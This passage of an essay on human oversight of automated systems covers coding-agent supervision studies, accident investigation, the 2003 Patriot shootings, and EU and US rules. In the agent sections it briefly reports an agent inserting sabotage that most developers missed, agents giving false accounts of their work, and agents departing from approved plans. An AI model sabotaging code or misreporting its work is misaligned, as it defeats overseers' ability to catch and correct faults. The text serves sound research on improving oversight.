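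Some developers saw a drawback to the tool. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they switched between agents, which was tiresome but refreshed their memory. One said that with the tool they ended up "not thinking as hard". Another described focusing more on overall progress and less on each agent. One would expect this from Endsley's finding that people who make decisions passively understand less.

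The developers also did not have to review or merge the code, so the measured gain in speed leaves out the work that takes longest when agents write quickly. If a programmer must also check the code, three agents may finish their tasks sooner, but their code may then wait for review.

### How often people approve and interrupt agents

Many coding agents request permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting.

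Most approval requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

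The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the figure may be too low for programmers protecting a real database. Anthropic also sells the product and used the results to justify making the automated check the default. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many harmless ones each would have blocked. Still, low motivation alone does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the testers had as little to lose at the start as at the end.

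People who carefully check an AI agent's code do not always check its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who did not. Reviewing the code can't make up for careless approvals, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

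People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues report that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could be better supervision or just less of it, depending on what they notice.

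Other records suggest that people correct agents frequently. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. Users who left all the coding to the agent objected about as often as the others, but their code contained 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. Frequent objections did not remove these weaknesses, and a missing security check is much harder to object to than a misplaced button. The sessions differed in other ways, so the agents may not account for the whole difference in security weaknesses.

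### Finding rare faults

Supervising a competent agent means looking for a few bad actions among many good ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer flags 90% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones. Signal detection theory calls these percentages her hit rate and false-alarm rate. She flags 9 bad actions and about 50 good ones, so only about 15% of her flags are correct.

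Most of her flags are false because bad actions are rare, as real problems are at the water plant. Getting better at spotting them would hardly help, since only 17% of her flags would be right even if she caught every bad action. If she wrongly flagged 0.9% of good actions instead of 5%, half of her flags would be right. To do that, she needs information that helps her recognize good actions quickly, such as a note that a command affects only a temporary copy of the data.

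A reviewer who responds to the false alarms by approving nearly everything leaves the agent almost unsupervised. If a task has 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad action is 63%. A reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions reduces the chance that one gets through to about 10%, while a reviewer who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, reduces it only to 58%.

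Long and colleagues describe an earlier study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring program explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Whether agents wear down the people who supervise them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures get worse with use. Nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, and its mistakes do not always show in the finished work, so a person has to supervise it while it runs. Supervision takes attention, an up-to-date picture of the agent's actions and enough expertise to recognise an error. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of agents weakens all three.

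They describe several ways this could happen. One is approval fatigue, their term for when repeated requests lead users to approve without reading. Users who delegate the hard parts of a job also stop practising them, and beginners may never learn them. People tend to prefer systems that interrupt them less and agree with them more, so developers have an incentive to remove the pauses that would make users think. Finally, developers train AI systems on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach the next version that bad actions are acceptable.

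The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's test directly supports approval fatigue, at least within a session. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from older automation, much as Bainbridge did. The colonoscopy study is the closest evidence from experts at work, but its results have other possible explanations. It is plausible that careless approvals damage later versions, but Mitchell and colleagues present this only as a possibility.

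*Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 programmers who use such agents, most of them very experienced. Twelve named losing their understanding of the code as a leading concern, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review. These are reported concerns, not measurements of either problem. A company could measure the effect by planting faults in code and running the kind of before-and-after test suggested for the water plant.

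Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important points and displays that help users regain awareness after an absence. They want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their expertise. Most of these measures come from research on earlier automation, and their effects on people who supervise AI agents are largely unknown.

### Awareness in a team of people and agents

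Several people usually share the supervision of an agent, which creates a risk that each relies on another to catch problems. For example, when an agent moves customer records, a programmer might approve its commands and a security engineer might limit which files it can open. The programmer may approve a command without reading it because she assumes the engineer's limits will block anything dangerous. The engineer may have set loose limits because he assumes she reads every command.

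Two people who supervise the same agent may both know what it is doing and still lack teamwork awareness, because neither knows what the other is checking. They can prevent this by writing down, before the agent starts, who checks which actions and what each person will do if they find a problem.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer watch individual actions and can stop them. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns over days or weeks and can redesign or retrain the AI system. Compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Like the members of a team in Endsley's account, these people need different information, but they also need to share some of it. If the systemic reviewer finds that the agent mishandles foreign addresses, the programmer needs to know before approving the next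 batch.

Agents can also fail to pass information to one another. Suppose the first agent renames a column in the customer database while a second agent rewrites the page that prints invoices. Each agent's work may pass its own tests, but the invoices will still fail because the page looks for the old name. The programmer can foresee this only if she knows how the two tasks depend on each other. ParallelPilot has a planning display for this purpose, and developers rated their understanding of such dependencies at 5.50 with the tool and 3.44 without it.

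### Checkpoints, summaries, sampling and limits

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises earlier interviews with developers, which found that they set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it as it works and review its work afterwards. The main remedies build on these practices, and each leaves a different gap.

| Remedy | What the supervisor does | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
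| Checkpoints | Approves plans and selected risky actions | Faults between checkpoints, or in a plan that the agent does not follow |
| Summaries | Follows several agents from one short overview | Faults that the summary leaves out |
| Sampling | Examines a random selection of actions closely | Any single fault outside the sample |
| Limits on scope | Decides in advance what the agent can reach or change | Faults within the limits |

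Checkpoints work best when there are few of them. Suppose that 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions cannot be undone, and that these include 5 of the 10 bad ones. If the reviewer examines only those 20, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, about 86% of the actions she flags are bad, instead of 15%. She also has only 20 requests to read, so approval fatigue is less likely. The other five bad actions go through, but somebody can undo them if a later review finds them.

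Users seem to want this arrangement. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of 21 preferred checks at key milestones, and another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The high rejection rate for plans in Anthropic's data suggests that people read plans more carefully than single commands, although plans may also need more changes. An agent may not follow the plan it was given, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do. The programmer therefore needs a second checkpoint to compare the agent's actions with the plan before anything irreversible happens.

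Summaries save the most reading. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words for a single task, which would take an average adult more than 13 minutes to read. AI agents have sometimes given false accounts of their own work, so a summary should draw on a log that ordinary software keeps, and each line should link to the command or code behind it. Otherwise the supervisor can tell that a task is finished but not whether it is right, which was roughly the situation of ParallelPilot's users.

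Sampling is a good way to measure how often an agent goes wrong, but a poor way to prevent any particular error. A reviewer who examines 50 random actions out of 1,000 will miss about 95% of the bad ones. If 1% of actions are bad, though, a reviewer who samples 300 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, and she has time to study each action. Sampling therefore suits Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer. It also lets a company discover faults that nobody thought to create a checkpoint for.

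Limits on an agent's scope work even if nobody is aware of what it is doing. If the agent can write only to a copy of the database, a wrong deletion wastes an hour but leaves the customer records intact. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. But limits fail if they get in the way too often. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

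An automated check like Anthropic's could replace many of the approvals. In the test with planted commands, it blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But by Bainbridge's argument, people who no longer review routine commands will have less practice when a serious one arrives.

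When migrating customer records, the programmer should first limit what the agent can do, because limits work even when the programmer is tired. The agent gets a copy of the records and no permission to delete the originals. The programmer then approves the plan, and later approves the switch to the new database after comparing record counts and totals that a separate program has computed. A colleague checks a random sample of the converted records. The dashboard is only for showing which agent needs attention.

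### Choosing the number of agents

Olsen and Goodrich proposed finding how many robots one operator can handle by adding robots until performance stops improving. With AI agents, the amount of completed work can keep rising while supervision gets worse, so a company should also plant harmless faults to see whether the supervisor notices them, as in the test of the water plant's new screen.

Suppose a programmer with two agents completes 10 tasks a day and catches 80% of planted faults. With four agents, she completes 18 tasks and catches 50%. If one task in ten contains a serious fault, she misses about 0.2 faults a day with two agents and 0.9 with four. Her output rises by 80%, but she misses 4.5 times as many faults. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a fault would do, which differs between a draft web page and a customer database.

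The test should be repeated with each new version of the agent. It should also be run late in the day and after weeks of routine work, because a supervisor who catches 80% of faults when she is fresh in the morning may catch far fewer after her fiftieth approval.

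## Judging an accident or a claim of human oversight

When people blame an accident on an operator's lack of awareness, or claim that a human oversees a system, they are making a statement about what the operator knows, often without any evidence of it. For example, at a water plant where an AI system sets the chlorine doses, the chlorine in the outgoing water might fall below its minimum one night while the operator is busy with a second plant. The investigator might write that the operator "lost situation awareness". A year earlier, the company might have assured the town that a trained operator oversaw every dose.

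### Whether lost awareness explains an accident

The psychologist John Flach gave an early warning against treating a loss of situation awareness as a cause. An investigator may say that an operator lost awareness because she was complacent, then cite her loss of awareness as evidence that she was complacent. In *Situation Awareness*, Flach (1995) accepted the term as a description of something that researchers should then explain, but called it "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when used as a cause.

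Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, applied the same objection to complacency and similar terms. They use "folk model" to mean a commonsense explanation that replaces one label with another instead of breaking the event into parts that somebody could check. Saying that the water operator did not raise the dose because "she lost awareness" leaves out the dead river sensor, the screen that hid it and the second plant, and it is hard to imagine a finding that would prove this explanation wrong.

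Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, concludes in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) that the label "loss of situation awareness" only reflects the gap between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. After an accident, the investigator knows which of the plant's hundreds of readings mattered. He can always find one that the operator had not taken in, because nobody takes in all of them. Dekker imagines a lawyer asking a doctor whether good care requires accurate awareness, and then whether the doctor knew about a drug reaction the patient had 18 years earlier in another state.

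Dekker cites a count in which 85% of Australian accident investigators' 1996 reports referred to a loss of situation awareness. He also describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost awareness and was therefore negligent in causing two deaths.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, arguing that claims about situation awareness can be proved wrong. They cited a large body of experiments in which researchers measured awareness separately from performance. In SAGAT, for example, the experimenter asks the questions before anyone knows how the run will end. If a new display left operators' SAGAT scores unchanged, the claim that it improves awareness would fail.

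Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, argues that critics of her model have misread it. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, summarise her separate reply to Dekker, in which she writes that the concept helps designers find out what to improve and does not imply blaming the operator. Consistent with this, Endsley and Sasangohar later attribute many spectacular failures to weak regulation, and note that American law does not require car makers to pass a regulator's tests before they sell automated driving features.

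Endsley and Sasangohar also write that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the folk-model critique. The reply did answer the charge that nobody can measure awareness. But an accident investigator cannot freeze the event and ask prepared questions, as researchers using SAGAT do in simulators, so SAGAT's success there does not show that the investigator has measured anything. The critique is therefore right about many accident reports, though not about the experiments.

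### Making the label testable

An investigator can do better by stating which fact the operator lacked, when she needed it and what she would have done with it. For the water plant, he might write two sentences that evidence could refute: "At 02:10 the operator did not know that the river reading was two hours old. If she had known, she would have raised the dose by 02:30."

To check the first sentence, he needs evidence of what she knew that does not depend on how the night ended, such as her phone calls, her handover notes and the record of the screens she opened. Investigators had similar evidence about the operator's phone use in Tempe and the cockpit conversation on Air France 447.

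He can check the second by replaying the night in a simulator with operators from other plants who have not heard about the accident. Suppose that 4 of 20 operators raise the dose in time with the existing screen, and 17 of another 20 do so when someone tells them the age of the river reading. Not knowing the reading's age then contributed to the accident. But 16 of 20 competent people also failed without that information, so the plant should change the screen before it considers retraining or dismissing the operator. If both groups had done equally badly, her ignorance of the reading's age would not explain the accident.

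The investigator should also look at nights when nothing went wrong. If operators left the river page closed on 70 of the last 100 such nights, the operator on duty during the accident was following normal practice. A report that covers only the night of the accident would make a plant-wide habit look like one person's lapse.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies each object on the radar from features such as speed and flight path. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends a coded query, called identification friend or foe, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

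During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was coming for them. The Tornado did not answer the coded query, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

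The British investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world and not just the threats in Iraq. They also found that the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

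British and US officials gave different accounts of the same event. The British defence minister's report, as quoted by The Register (2004), referred to inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have identified the Tornado. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the crew that fired on it had followed the rules and acted in perceived self-defence.

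The F/A-18 was shot down on 2 April. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) reconstructs the event. A false track of a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The launchers were in automatic mode, so the system fired without anyone making a further decision. The officer may have thought of the order as preparation, but in that mode it amounted to permission to fire.

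According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who control Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance across the whole campaign and noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on just 1 sortie in 1,000, a rate invented here for illustration, it would have shown 41 false missiles and 9 real ones, so more than four in five missile icons would have been wrong. The example shows why crews had reason to doubt the icons, although they were trained to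 trust them.

The board found that the identification equipment performed poorly, that Patriot units could not combine their radar data with data from other sensors, and that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the board thought the system had too much autonomy and that crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

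John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for over 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). He traces the shootings to operators having to supervise an automated system without being trained for that role. Crews practised fixed drills, which taught them to carry out an engagement but not to judge whether the computer was right. He doubts that keeping a person in the loop protects anyone if that person lacks the expertise to disagree with the machine.

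The crew that shot down the Tornado did lack situation awareness, since they mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. The claim is also testable, because the inquiry established what the screen had shown and which information was missing. But it explains little by itself. The crew misunderstood the situation (level 2) because the computer had already interpreted the radar data for them, and they could not check that interpretation within a minute.

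The inquiries also show that people can use the term without blaming operators. The Defense Science Board listed situational awareness among the shortfalls, by which it meant the missing links between sensors. This resembles the systems view of Stanton and Salmon, who, according to Carsten and Vanderhaegen, accept much of Dekker's criticism of individual awareness but want to keep the concept for whole systems. The board's use of the term led it to recommend better links, software and training. If it had concluded only that the crews lost awareness, the Army could have replaced the crews without fixing the problem.

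### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish writes, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, that this may happen "accidentally or intentionally".

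The legal outcome of the Tempe crash resembles her description. Prosecutors charged the test vehicle's operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, although the company had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's emergency braking. The Patriot crews fit the description less well, because Central Command found that they had followed their rules.

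The idea does not excuse every operator. The Tempe operator was looking at her phone and could have put it down, so she bore some responsibility. Elish is concerned with responsibility that exceeds a person's control. One way to check for this is to list what the operator could have known and done in the time available, then see whether they are being blamed for anything not on the list. An organisation can make the same list before an accident. If it names a person as the safeguard but gives them too little information or time to intervene, it has in effect decided in advance that they will take the blame.

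### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The law's list of such systems includes safety components in the supply of water, so it could cover the dosing system if that counts as a safety component. The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

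- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it, in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Under a different article, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

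These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems that are exclusively for military use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias and requires much of what the research recommends. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum time they must have to act. A company could provide a manual, a training course and a stop button without finding out whether its operators notice errors such as a wrong dose.

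American weapons policy is looser about the human role. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch on a weapon.

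The directive also requires realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review if a person supervises them. A Patriot battery in automatic mode seems to fit this description.

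The exemption makes sense when missiles arrive faster than people can decide about them. But it depends on the supervisor being able to step in, which the crews of 2003 mostly could not do. Under either set of rules, someone still has to show that the overseer can do the job.

### What the tests of military AI agents leave out

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence current testing methods could justify in such systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested.

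They found eight such assumptions, and AI agents weaken all of them. For example, testers usually assume that their results stay valid until somebody declares a change to the system. An agent that remembers earlier work can change its behaviour while its software stays the same. Suppose such an agent maintains a naval group's picture of ships and aircraft and passes it from one watch officer to the next. If it includes its own guesses with the sensor reports and does not mark which are which, the new officer cannot tell how much to trust the picture.

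If an AI agent rearranges priorities, the commander may be unable to tell whether it is responding to new intelligence or has misread the order, because both produce the same change on the screen. The commander sees the change without understanding it, and so cannot predict what the agent will do next.

One of the eight assumptions is that a human operator can control the system, which means the operator has an accurate mental model of it, enough awareness, and the authority and time to step in. Richard and colleagues call this supervisability. They propose claims that testers could try to support for the other seven assumptions, such as that the agent behaves acceptably within a narrowly defined mission. They assess no methods for supervisability and leave that to later research.

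They give two reasons. Evidence about operators requires experiments with people, which fell outside the documents they reviewed, even though they sorted practices partly by whether those practices tested people and machines together. They also argue that nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system too much until testers have measured how reliable it is. This requirement is an obstacle when an agent's behaviour drifts, but less of one in a test with planted faults, because the experimenter already knows which outputs are wrong.

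Richard and colleagues write that without criteria for awareness, time and workload, the promise of oversight rests on "the presence of an operator rather than on evidence that oversight is exercised". They saw only public documents, so classified programmes may do more. They inferred the weaknesses from how agents and tests work, without running trials, and they do not judge any particular system.

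Operators may approve most recommendations out of habit or because the system is reliable, so Richard and colleagues suggest recording when operators reject one and why. These records help, but the number of rejections depends on how many recommendations were bad. An evaluator therefore has to plant some bad ones to find out how often operators catch them.

### Testing a claim of oversight

The company's full assurance to the town reads, "A trained operator oversees every dose and can stop the system at any time." The AI system sets a dose every ten minutes unless the operator objects, and she also supervises a second plant. An evaluator can test the claim by checking what information she has, how long she has to act, whether she has the authority to do so, and how many planted faults she catches.

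The evaluator lists the ways the dosing system could go wrong and checks whether each would show on the operator's screens. The operator can tell that a river reading is old if the screen shows when it was taken. However closely she watches, she cannot tell that an outlet sensor is stuck at 0.8 unless a second sensor gives her a reading to compare it with.

For each fault, the evaluator measures the time from the first visible sign to the last moment when a new dose would still help. On the wet afternoon, that was 20 minutes. If the operator spends 15 minutes at a stretch on the other plant, she may have only 5 minutes left when she looks back. The company should test her with both plants running, because the claim covers her actual job, which includes both.

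The evaluator checks the operator's **authority** by finding out what happens when someone uses the stop button. If the rules require a call to the duty manager, and the manager takes 12 minutes to answer at night, the operator cannot stop the system "at any time". Operators may also hesitate if the company has criticised colleagues for stopping it needlessly. Stopping must also lead to a safe state. On the wet afternoon, switching the system off would have held the dose at 2.0, which was too low, so the operator also needed the authority and skill to set a new one.

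Suppose a test of fault detection has ten operators each work a simulated eight-hour shift with 48 dosing decisions, 6 of which contain planted faults. That makes 60 faults and 420 correct doses.

| Stage | Faults left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 60 | |
| Visible on the operator's screens | 45 | 15 left no sign that she could see |
| Noticed | 30 | 15 occurred while she watched the other plant or trusted the dose |
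| Noticed in time | 24 | 6 came to light too late for a new dose to help |
| Corrected | 21 | 3 were still waiting for the duty manager |

The operators prevented harm from 21 of 60 faults, or 35%. With so few faults, a rough range for the true rate is 24% to 48%. The rate in real work is probably lower, because people find fewer faults when faults are rare. One dose in eight was wrong in the test, compared with perhaps one in 1,000 in real work.

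The evaluator also counts the good doses that operators rejected. If they rejected 12 of the 420, that is 2.9%, or about four a day at each plant. The company can probably accept that rate, as long as it does not start discouraging operators from objecting.

The table also shows what to repair. Letting operators act without the duty manager would raise the rate only to 24 of 60, or 40%. Adding a second outlet sensor and other independent readings, so that all 60 faults become visible, would raise it to about 47% if operators handled the newly visible faults as well as the others. Both changes together would raise it to about 53%. To go much further, the company would have to help operators notice more, for instance by assigning each of them one plant instead of two. It should also test whether a simple automatic rule, such as rejecting any dose based on a river reading more than an hour old,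 catches more faults than the operators do.

Some planted faults can also go into everyday work. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to see whether screeners notice. The water company could occasionally show an operator a wrong dose while the software keeps the pump at the correct one. It would have to reveal the test within about a minute, because an operator must not act for long on false information about a running plant.

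The regulator and the company should agree before the test on a pass mark and on when the result expires. Richard and colleagues recommend expiry conditions for evidence about agents, and the same reasoning applies to evidence about the people who supervise them. The company should repeat the test after an update to the dosing system, when operators take on another plant, or when the share of doses they reject falls sharply.

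Given these results, the company would have to replace its original claim with something like this: "One operator supervises two plants. In simulator tests this year, operators corrected about a third of planted dosing faults in time. A quarter of the faults did not show on their screens. Operators need a manager's permission to stop the system."
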